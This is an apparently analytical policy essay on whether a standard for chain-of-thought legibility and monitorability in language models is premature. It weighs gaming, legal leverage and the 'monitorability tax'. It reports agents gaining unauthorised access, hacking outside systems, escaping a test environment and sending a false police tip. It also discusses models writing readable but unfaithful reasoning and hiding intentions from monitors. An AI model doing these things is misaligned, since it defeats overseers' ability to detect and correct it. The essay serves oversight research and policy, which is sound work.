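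Researchers are not close to a general faithfulness score, because the available tests cover different faults, NSG mixes faithfulness with consistency, and there is nothing to check a score against. Monitorability can't be compared between companies until they run the same tests with the same monitor. It is too early to set a pass mark for any of these measures, including legibility, because nobody has shown how much safer a model that scores 99% is than one that scores 95%.

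The measure closest to ready would also have missed much of the recent decline. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remained legible.

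## Would a standard written now freeze a flawed measure of legibility?

The argument that a standard written now would freeze a flawed measure combines four claims: any score a committee chose today would be wrong in some respect, the committee would be slow to correct it, developers would shape their models to do well on it, and new kinds of models would make it less relevant even if nobody gamed it. Some of these claims apply to a pass mark but hardly at all to a definition.

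### Would the score be wrong?

A standard written now would almost certainly freeze a flawed measure of legibility. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems, describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as "poorly understood".

Even careful proposals go out of date quickly. In the first version of their paper, in July 2026, Davies and Bearman recommended that companies report what share of a model's reasoning is in human language. By November they recommended reporting the average grade on a 0 to 4 readability scale instead, so a committee that had adopted the July measure would already need to amend its standard. The July measure can give a high score to text that no reader could follow. If the hiring model wrote "Ledger Reed under under folding, Marsh keeps the spoon, so Reed," the text would score 100% because every word is English.

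The readability scale is better, but it doesn't detect omissions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A model that omits this information could still get a perfect readability grade.

The best reply is to use several measures at once. Davies and Bearman's five indicators are outside access to the raw text and to details of the model's design; readability; faithfulness; the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor; and how much the text helps the monitor. If a model's text stayed readable while more harmful behaviour got past the monitor, the fourth indicator would show it, provided nobody averaged the five into one score. But the indicators can share faults, since most depend on the same text and often on language models as graders.

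How much the score's flaws would matter depends on what people use it for. A readability grade that misses omissions is still good at detecting gibberish, but it would be dangerous to use it as proof that a model is safe to release.

### How quickly could a committee correct it?

ISO/IEC allows a project 36 months to reach its approval stage, and the standard on demographic differences in biometrics took 45 months from approval to publication. Davies and Bearman's bibliography lists five system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) that Anthropic published between February and September 2026. At that pace, Anthropic would publish more than twenty during a 36-month project.

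Findings can also reverse within one project. In March 2026, OpenAI reported the reassuring result that models control their chains of thought poorly. Six months later, it reported that Astra was substantially better at this than earlier models.

After a committee corrects a standard, laws and contracts that cite the earlier edition by date still refer to that edition until someone amends the reference. An undated reference applies to whichever edition is current.

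Standards also cite other documents, so a correction can get stuck at more than one point. Suppose a law requires a readability grade of at least 3.5 under a standard from 2028, and the standard uses grading instructions that a research group maintains. In 2030 the group finds that its instructions lead graders to mark down clear reasoning in Chinese, and it publishes a corrected version.

| The law cites | The standard cites | When does the correction apply? |
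|---|---|---|
| The 2028 edition | Version 1 of the instructions | After the committee revises the standard and lawmakers amend the law |
| The current edition | Version 1 of the instructions | After the committee revises the standard |
| The current edition | The current instructions | Immediately |

The option in the last row looks best, but it lets a research group change companies' legal duties by editing a few sentences. A grade of 3.5 might also become much easier or harder to reach under the new instructions, without any vote on the change. Partly for such reasons, legal systems often require dated references, so references are least flexible where a standard has the most legal force. US federal regulations can incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and the EU's Official Journal cites particular editions, such as EN 18286:2026.

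The choice of grader raises the same problem. If the standard named one company's model as the grader, the test would become unusable when the company withdrew that model. If it called for "a current leading model", the same text could get a different score with every release.

An expiry date would help because a bad metric would lapse after, say, 18 months unless its supporters won a vote to keep it. Normally, its opponents have to win a vote to remove it. The only type of ISO/IEC document with a fixed lifespan can last six years, which is far too long for this subject, but a law or contract could set its own limit. But if the committee missed the deadline, a law that set a pass mark would have no test to apply, so the committee might renew a test it no longer trusted.

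A definition doesn't need such frequent revision, because the difference between text that people can follow and text that accurately reflects the model's reasoning will be the same for the next model.

### Training on the score

Suppose Alder, the lender, adjusted its system to do well on the particular loans in a fairness test. The score would become uninformative, but the loan records would still exist, and an auditor could use them to calculate a different metric. Training a model to get a better legibility score is more harmful because it changes the reasoning text that every other check relies on. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker found that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

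A readability score is less obviously dangerous than a penalty for bad intentions, since an honest text can also be readable. "I chose Reed because Reed came first" would get the top score. But the score is still dangerous because the grader sees only the text and can't tell why the model made its choice.

Suppose the hiring model writes one of two texts when the order of the applications decides its choice. A quarter of the time it writes "both ok, first again, Reed", which the grader finds scrappy and gives a 2. The rest of the time it writes the tidy paragraph about budgets, which gets a 4. The average is 3.5. If the developer rewards higher grades in training, the model will learn to write the tidy paragraph every time, and the average will rise to 4. The order will still decide just as many cases, but the model will no longer write the text that revealed this.

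OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, although its policy is to avoid this. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough training pressure of this kind would cause harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is fairly reassuring about accidents, but a company that needed a certain score to sell its model would have a reason to apply much more pressure deliberately.

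Training on the text can also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The method doesn't need a monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour, so the model isn't learning to fool a particular monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because of compression, one because of training against a monitor, and one because of training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

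This is a serious objection to the view that any training on the text ruins it, but it doesn't remove the problem with the hiring model. A paragraph that argues for Reed already predicts very well that the model will choose Reed, yet it leaves out the real cause, which is the order of the applications.

Korbak and colleagues also see possible benefits in supervising the reasoning directly, and they warn that a firm commitment not to do so could rule out better safety methods. A standard that banned all training on the chain of thought might therefore freeze a mistake too.

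### Choosing between models

A standard could allow companies to use the score only for evaluation. This would remove the most direct pressure, but developers would still use the score to choose which model to release. Korbak and colleagues recommend something similar when they suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the partly trained model, if monitorability falls during training.

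Suppose a company trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the highest legibility score. The versions differ in how much a reader can learn from their reasoning, with a standard deviation of 1 point. They also differ in polish, which raises the score without helping the reader learn more, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the score is 1² + 2² = 5, and only a fifth of it comes from differences in what a reader can learn. The released version will score about 3.2 points above average, but only about 0.6 of that will be real improvement.

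In this case the company still does better than by picking at random. But more polished reasoning might be less candid, as with the tidy paragraph about budgets. If the correlation between polish and real informativeness is below −0.5 in this example, releasing the version with the highest score will on average give a less informative model than picking at random, even though no one has trained on the score.

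Selecting a model by its score has a much weaker effect than training on that score. Choosing one of eight versions uses three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, while training can use the score in many thousands of small adjustments. But companies usually build the next model on the methods that produced the last one, so the effect of selection can accumulate.

Korbak and colleagues also describe less obvious routes. Developers read chains of thought to find flaws in their training tasks. If a model writes that it is exploiting a flaw, they fix the flaw and the model loses that reward, while a model that exploits the flaw without mentioning it keeps the reward. Over many training runs, this could favour models that don't mention the flaws they exploit, even though nobody graded their chains of thought.

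Held-out tests, which use questions that developers haven't seen, are a partial remedy. Guan and colleagues released most, but not all, of the data for OpenAI's monitorability tests. A model can't memorise unpublished questions, but a polished style carries over to new ones, so a held-out readability test would probably reward that style just as much as a public test would.

Outside evaluators can do more because they can ask how the company got its score. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are starting work inside the company. An evaluator in that position could ask how many versions the company had scored and whether the score ever entered training, which someone who sees only the published number can't tell. The accidental grading at OpenAI shows that a company may not know the answer itself until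 it investigates.

Davies and Bearman try to reduce gaming by specifying what companies should report and letting them choose the test. About ten researchers commented on their list of indicators, and the most substantive advice was to avoid prescribing particular methods. The drawback, as with fairness metrics, is that a company can choose a test that makes it look good.

Gaming is therefore a strong objection to a pass mark. It is a weaker objection to publishing scores, but still a moderate one, because a published score also affects which models companies release.

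### Models that need the text less

A score can also lose its meaning when models change. The main design of concern is the looped Transformer, which runs each token through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives two published examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

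Researchers have looped tiny models many more times. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a 7-million-parameter model that kept improving at hard Sudoku puzzles past 20,000 steps. But according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online post, the largest published looped language model used only two loops, so it is unclear whether very deep looping is worthwhile in large, general language models.

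Other designs carry the model's internal state from one token to the next, alongside the text. Raschka describes an experiment in which a small model of this kind solved maths problems just as accurately with shorter reasoning. After further training to follow instructions, its reasoning was no longer shorter.

GPT-6 Astra may be the first leading model to use looping. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported this days before the model's release in September 2026, and Kahn (2026) repeated it as fact in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*. OpenAI has not confirmed it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks looping is likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

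OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has shown that looping is the reason. Pachocki attributed the general decline to causes other than architecture, and Raschka thinks a more capable model may write shorter reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes. Even if the reports about Astra are wrong, a text-based standard is still under threat. The November paper that Pachocki co-wrote found that ordinary improvements in initial training also help models reason without text.

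Looping would also complicate certification. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops after training. If so, an auditor might test a model at two loops and the company might later run it at twenty. The certificate would still name the same model, but that model could do far more work without writing anything down.

### Readable text that no longer matters

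A standard on written reasoning would give companies some reason to keep it, since a model that wrote nothing would fail. But if the standard tested only readability, a company could pass with text that the model no longer needed. A later version of the hiring model might compare the two applications internally, choose Reed, and then write the same clear paragraph about budgets, which would get the same grade as before.

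The test questions could go out of date in a similar way, as models learn to solve them without writing. Suppose a standard lists 200 maths problems, spread evenly from ones that take a strong student almost no time to ones that take an hour. A model that can solve problems of up to six minutes without writing needs written reasoning for 180 of them. A model that can solve problems of up to 40 minutes that way needs it for only about 67. AISI measured roughly that change between the best earlier model and Astra. Both models might write clearly on all 200 problems and get the same score, but the score would mean much less for the second model.

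A committee could require testers to alter or remove a model's written reasoning and check whether its answers get worse. That would reward companies for models that use this reasoning. The test wouldn't guarantee that the reasoning was honest, but a model that had stopped using it would fail.

A monitor can catch misbehaviour from text that a model produces but doesn't need for its task. The absence of any sign of misbehaviour in such text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so a certificate shouldn't rely on it.

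The standard could also say when it should be retired. If a monitor catches 60% of bad behaviour from a model's actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the reasoning is worth protecting. If the figures are 84% and 86%, either the reasoning has become less informative or monitoring of actions has improved. In either case, Davies and Bearman suggest reconsidering the priority given to the chain of thought. A review that starts when the gap between the two figures closes would suit the subject better than one that starts after five years.

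### Company metrics can freeze too

Without a standard, companies would keep using their own metrics, and those can also become hard to change. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began reporting how much the chain of thought helps its monitors, and it continued to do so in later system cards. A company that wants to compare each model with the last has a good reason to keep the same test, even after its researchers know of a better one.

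Private metrics are easier to change than formal standards. OpenAI published a correction to its method for planted influences four months after the original paper, without needing a vote in thirty countries. But outsiders are less likely to find mistakes in a test when they can't see all the data. Waiting for the science to mature therefore also risks freezing a flawed measure, with less public scrutiny.

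### Which clauses would freeze?

| Type of clause | Would it freeze a flawed measure? |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | Very likely, because all four claims apply |
| Named test method | Likely if laws cite a dated edition, less so if the test expires soon |
| Published results, with the test described | Partly, because companies can change tests but will still favour models that score well |
| Duty to test and keep records | Only slightly, though companies may stick to a familiar test |
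| Definitions | Hardly, because there is no score to game |

A definition can still be too narrow. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions that models sometimes reason in code comments when their chain of thought is switched off. A standard that defined written reasoning as the text in a model's designated reasoning section would miss those comments, and a company could comply while its model reasoned elsewhere. The definition should cover reasoning wherever the model writes it.

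## What leverage would a reasoning-legibility standard give?

No standards body can order OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. A voluntary standard gains force only when others use it, such as when a legislature refers to it, a buyer puts it in a contract, or a judge treats it as evidence of reasonable care. It can also help rival developers coordinate if each would keep its models' reasoning legible provided the others did. In the EU, following a standard can bring a presumption of conformity with the law, but the Commission's request for AI standards leaves out general-purpose models, so a legibility standard for those models can't currently offer that benefit.

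### What two state laws require

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name a standard, and a developer could probably comply by explaining why it uses none.

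The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same topics but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

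A standard would make developers' promises specific enough to enforce under the state laws. Suppose a developer called Cedar writes in its framework that it "values legible reasoning and monitors it where appropriate". Nobody could show that Cedar had broken this promise. With an agreed standard, Cedar could instead commit to testing every new model by the method in clause 5 and giving the results to outside evaluators before release. If Cedar then released an untested model, New York could sue it for ignoring its own framework. If Cedar had also told the public that it ran the test, both states' bans on materially false statements could apply.

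Cedar doesn't have to make the promise, though, and can withdraw it. Both laws let a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Cedar could drop clause 5, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a stricter federal law. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting agencies start formal standard-setting and then hold companies to the result. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the lighter approach, arguing that the field "still lacks agreed-upon standards on dangerous behavior", so disclosure should come first and supply the evidence for later rules. A lack of agreed standards is a fair description of the science on reasoning text, but it also means that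 somebody has to collect comparable evidence, which companies won't produce if each invents its own test.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". They see SB 53 as a way to reduce this dilemma, because companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check it. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. An official can check whether Cedar ran the test in clause 5, but the phrase "where appropriate" gives an official little to check.

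### From voluntary to mandatory

California is already preparing to go further with SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026 and which creates a state commission to write standards for people who audit AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. That version required the commission to evaluate existing standards, including those from standards-setting organisations, and to review its own at least once a year. Failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable.

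On 18 November California published recommendations for a stronger law. The state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

If California adopts this plan, its officials will need text quickly, and an obvious place to look is a document that a recognised committee has already agreed on. An early reasoning-legibility standard could therefore have much more influence than its voluntary status suggests. Any mistakes in it could be just as influential, although a yearly review would catch them sooner than ISO/IEC's five-year cycle.

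### What the EU's code requires

The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

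The chapter on safety, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions the chain of thought several times.

| What the code covers | Is it a commitment for companies that sign? |
|---|---|
| Giving independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of the most capable version on the market, and of the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes, where these chains exist, with an exception for models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one |
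| Describing the model's architecture to the EU's AI Office, and how it differs from the company's other models | Yes, at a high level |
| Describing the limits of each safety measure | Yes |
| Monitoring hidden chains of thought after release | No, this is one example of a method |
| Filtering out training data that might make the chain of thought unfaithful | No, this is an example |
| Finding ways to make reasoning more transparent | No, this is an example of an "emerging" measure |

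The commitments on access are stronger than anything in the two state laws. A company that signs must also let evaluators publish, normally with a delay of no more than 30 business days. It must not train its models on the evaluators' test runs without permission, which removes one way of gaming a test.

But evaluators get the chains of thought only "if available". A company whose next model reasoned without writing anything down would have nothing to hand over and wouldn't break this commitment. It would have to tell the AI Office about the new architecture, so officials would have a warning but no clear ground to object.

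A standard would help most with the promise that companies make, when they sign the code, to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The code leaves that phrase open, so Cedar could now call almost any test of its model's reasoning state of the art. If there were an agreed method, the AI Office could ask Cedar why it had used something weaker. The effect might extend beyond Europe, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of developers.

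### Buyers, insurers and courts

A private standard can bind companies without a law. Shops follow the payment card industry's security standard because their contracts with banks and card companies require them to. A large buyer of AI could also use its contracts to set requirements for reasoning text. For example, a government department might buy agents only from developers that report monitorability by an agreed method, and require those developers to notify it if the result falls.

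An insurer has an even more direct interest in the figures. Suppose a bank's AI agents would cause ten serious incidents a year if nobody stopped them, at $1 million each. A monitor that catches 85% of them leaves an expected annual loss of $1.5 million, while one that catches 60% leaves $4 million. An insurer that trusted these figures could charge the bank $2.5 million less a year if it used the first monitor, which would give the bank a reason to prefer models that are easy to monitor. But the insurer can trust the catch rates only if they come from the same test and that test predicts what happens at the bank. A standard could provide a common test fairly soon, but ensuring that it is predictive depends on research.

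Buyers also need an alternative. If every leading model becomes harder to monitor in the same year, a bank can refuse to buy any of them, use an older model, or accept the risk. A single bank will probably accept the risk, while a national government might be able to get a version made for it.

A standard can also matter after something has gone wrong, because US courts often accept industry standards as evidence of whether a defendant in a negligence case took reasonable care. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, though. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply them.

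Neither side in a case about an AI agent has much to cite today. If an agent from Cedar damaged a company's systems, the company would have to argue from first principles that a careful developer would have kept the agent's reasoning monitorable. If there were a standard, the company's lawyers could quote it. The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue under it, but it leaves their existing remedies alone, so the company could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

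The same standard would help Cedar if Cedar had followed it, which is fine if the standard is good. But if it tested only readability, Cedar could tell the court it had followed expert recommendations, even though its model wrote readable paragraphs that left out the real reasons for its actions.

### The monitorability tax

Many people inside the leading companies want to keep reasoning legible. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (Korbak et al.), whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. But a company that follows this advice when its competitors don't may lose business to them.

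*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability. A model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words might perform as well and be cheaper to run, so a developer that sticks with words would give up the saving.

Suppose Cedar has one rival, Elm, and each can keep legible reasoning or switch to a cheaper, opaque design. For each company that keeps legible reasoning, Cedar and Elm each gain $4 million a year, because fewer accidents frighten customers away from AI in general. Keeping it costs a company $3 million, which is the tax. If only one company switches, it also takes $3 million of business from the other. The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars, with Cedar's first.

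| | Elm keeps | Elm switches |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar keeps | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| Cedar switches | 7, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Elm keeps legible reasoning, Cedar earns 5 by keeping it too and 7 by switching. If Elm switches, Cedar loses 2 by keeping legible reasoning and breaks even by switching. Cedar does better by switching whatever Elm does, and the same is true for Elm. Both therefore switch and earn nothing, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept legible reasoning.

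A voluntary standard doesn't change these numbers by itself. Cedar and Elm could announce that they follow it, and each would still gain by quietly switching. To change them, the standard has to make switching visible, and somebody has to react when a company switches.

Suppose both companies publish results from the same test, and a company that switches alone loses $3 million because customers can see that its rival is easier to monitor. Switching alone now earns $4 million instead of $7 million, so neither company wants to switch if it expects the other to keep legible reasoning. But if Cedar expects Elm to switch, it will still switch too, because keeping legible reasoning would leave it $2 million worse off. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure could give developers the assurance they need, and in this version of the example it could do so without a fine. A fine of more than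 $2 million for switching would be more dependable, because each company would then keep legible reasoning whatever it expected the other to do.

Whether any of this works depends on the size of the tax.

| Tax per company | Without a shared standard | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | Both keep legible reasoning | No change |
| $1–8 million | Both switch | Both can keep it, if switching is visible and costly enough |
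| Over $8 million | Both switch | Both still prefer to switch together, so only a law would stop them |

In the last row, a law might still be justified, because the example counts only the companies' own gains. The public also benefits if fewer agents misbehave.

A third developer outside the agreement would make it harder to sustain. If that developer used the opaque design and took $6 million of business from each company that kept legible reasoning, Cedar and Elm would each lose $1 million by cooperating and would do better to switch to the opaque design. Delaney and colleagues therefore consider domestic laws and international agreements as well as voluntary ones, and recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance before they know which of these they will need.

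Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would lose by keeping their models' reasoning in words. Soon after the report came out, one of its authors described an informal poll of technical AI safety researchers. The median guess was that by the time AI could match people at most tasks, models that reason without words would be about ten times as efficient, though the answers varied enormously. The author thought a gap of more than about three times would probably break any coordination.

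The author also worried that holding back opaque designs could backfire. Companies might cooperate for a few years while computing power kept growing. If the agreement then collapsed, they would all apply far more computing power to the opaque designs at once, and capabilities could jump dangerously. But the agreement would also have given people a few more years to study models they partly understood and use them for safety research. The author was undecided but leaned towards preserving the chain of thought.

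This worry applies to a standard that keeps companies from using a cheaper design, but hardly to one that only requires them to measure and report, because companies would not be holding back progress that they could release later. But a reporting standard would do less to keep reasoning legible, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and reported that Astra could do far more tasks without any chain of thought than its predecessors could. The press covered this, and Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model and called for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman conclude from the criticism that losing monitorability harms a developer's reputation, but that this may not be enough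 of a deterrent, since OpenAI released the model anyway.

The case does show that a company will sometimes publish bad news about its model's reasoning when no law requires it to disclose that particular finding. It also shows that disclosure can leave a release decision entirely to the company. If Astra had been a medicine, a regulator would have read the report before the release. The public read it when the model was already coming out, so criticism could hardly have affected that decision, though it could still affect the next model.

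It is harder to say what would have happened under different rules. OpenAI might have let monitorability fall further if it had not expected to publish the result. The decline may also have come mostly from general improvements in the model. If so, OpenAI could have avoided it only by releasing a much weaker model, and Astra would belong in the last row of the table, where reputational pressure has little effect.

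The lack of a common test probably also softened the criticism. In the Cedar and Elm example, publishing results worked because customers could see which company had switched. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also reported concerns about their own newest models, but critics could compare Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, using OpenAI's own tests.

A standard with a minimum level wouldn't necessarily have stopped the release either. It would have applied only if OpenAI had adopted it in its framework, and SB 53 would still have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework afterward.

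### The case for a legal duty

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with incidents from the summer of 2026. Over several days, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Researchers later found that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

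After an incident like these, investigators want to know what the agent was trying to do, when it began, and whether anyone could have stopped it. They can learn part of this from logs of its actions. The chain of thought can add what the agent wrote about its aims at the time, which is useful evidence even if incomplete. OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity, but the monitor wasn't running. A duty to keep reasoning legible would have achieved little there without a duty to monitor it.

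Existing laws also depend on monitoring in a way their drafters may not have intended. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they learn of it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. But a developer that can't follow its model's reasoning is less likely to notice the deception. Suppose a developer's models deceive it in this way ten times every year. If it notices eight cases one year and only two the next because its new model is harder to monitor, it will file fewer reports and appear to have become safer. This is a good argument for a separate duty to report how well the monitoring works.

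LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A company could report an incident on time after deleting the chains of thought that would explain it. In Europe, the scope of the AI Act's reporting duty is itself uncertain, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. A standard could specify which records to keep and for how long without needing a legibility score.

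### Objections

The burden on developers is a strong objection to requiring a particular design but a weak one to requiring disclosure. A company that must keep its models' reasoning legible bears the whole monitorability tax, however large it is, while its competitors in other countries may bear none. Davies and Bearman point out that a disclosure requirement limits only what developers report, and that developers already publish long safety documents with each model.

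Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Rivals could train models on raw chains of thought, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information. Both state laws let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the removal and keep the full version for five years. That protects Cedar's secrets but also lets it remove details an outsider would need to check its claims. Letting a few trusted evaluators read the raw text under confidentiality rules, much as the EU's code does, addresses most of the concern.

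A standard could also make people careless. Suppose a bank's monitor catches 85 of every 100 harmful actions and its staff catch about half of the rest, so seven or eight get through. If the bank then stops the staff checks to save money because the model has a certificate for legible reasoning, 15 get through, even if the certificate is accurate.

Finally, the companies subject to the standard would help write it. They have the raw chains of thought, the computing power and many of the researchers, so a committee that excluded them would know much less. In the June version of SB 813, businesses that develop or use AI had two of the commission's seven seats, which seems a reasonable balance on paper. Experts also move between policy work and the companies. After working on Carnegie's report about SB 53, one writer joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI.

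Developers on a committee could exert this kind of influence in good faith. They could recommend a readability grade because it is the best-tested measure available, and they would also know that their own models score close to 100% on it.

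## What could a standards body responsibly write now?

News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no report of a standards body opening a project on models' written reasoning. A committee could still be discussing one, since proposals often circulate only among members. SC 42's broad project on large language models could also later cover the subject. The closest official document is the voluntary advice on incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, which covers monitoring agents and keeping evidence.

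OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and for national and international standards that complement each other. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She argues that companies should share their evidence first.

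### Prescribe the test or the information?

The Frontier Model Forum wants standardised tests that give each model a score, which developers would report when they release the model. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five kinds of information and choose most of the tests themselves.

| Kind of information | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The raw reasoning text, for qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, with details of the model's design that they can check |
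| Naturalness | The average readability grade from 0 to 4, for several types of task |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use |
| Uplift | How well monitors do with only the actions, only the reasoning, and both |

The five properties form a chain. The text has to exist and affect the answer, be readable by people, be true to the model's reasoning, let a monitor catch harm, and reveal something the model's actions don't already show. The hiring model fails at the third property, faithfulness.

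Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates found in research papers, company documents and other sources. Each candidate received 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders can verify the result, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely companies are to agree to disclose it. They generally chose the candidate with the highest total for each link in the chain, which is why uplift made the list with 16 points even though a count of real cases in which misbehaviour got past a monitor scored 18 and did not.

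They admit two weaknesses in this scoring. They defined only the scores 1 and 5, so the scores in between are a matter of judgement. Also, nobody scored the candidates independently. Davies assigned the points, and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the original version, reviewed them. Both weaknesses affect the choice of detection rates over real cases of evasion. The two candidates scored the same except on whether a validated method exists, where detection rates got 3 and real cases got 2, both undefined scores. If another scorer had given real cases one more point there, the two would have tied.

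Most of the other choices look more robust. Doubling the weight on informativeness would leave the same candidate first for every link and remove the two ties that Davies and Bearman had to break by judgement. The list is a good first draft, but a committee should have several people score the candidates separately before making any of them compulsory.

The list has also changed once already. The July version included access to the reasoning text but not details of the model's design. Davies and Bearman added those details after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

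They leave the choice of test open partly to limit gaming, but this means nobody can compare the results. Suppose Cedar and Elm, the two developers from the discussion of leverage, each report how much misbehaviour a monitor catches on their own tests and on a shared test with the same monitor.

| | Own test | Shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 90% | 55% |
| Elm | 70% | 65% |

A bank that saw only the first column would choose Cedar, although Elm's model is easier to monitor on the shared test. With 200 misbehaving runs from each model, the ten-point gap on that test is about twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

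Disclosure can't reassure rivals unless the results are comparable. Cedar could switch to an opaque design, move to an easier test in the same year and report no change. Davies and Bearman partly accept this. They fix the readability scale and want companies to measure detection and uplift in standardised scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with letting the developer choose the test.

A standard could ask each company to report two scores, one from a shared test and one from the company's own test. The shared test would let evaluators compare companies, while a company's own test could be newer and harder. If a company's shared score rose from 65% to 90% in a year while its score on its own test stayed at 70%, an evaluator would have reason to ask whether the company had built its model around the shared test.

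Somebody would have to maintain the shared test and replace it often. At each changeover, developers should run the old and new tests on the same model. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 72% on the new one, and its successor scores 70% on the new one. The successor has lost two points, but it would seem to have lost ten if developers had run only the old test on the first model.

### Models still in development

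Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each release, but Ryan Greenblatt and two co-authors would start earlier. Their Redwood Research paper, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), covers any general-purpose model a company has internally, including research prototypes, if the model is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. A company can drop a design more easily while it is still a prototype.

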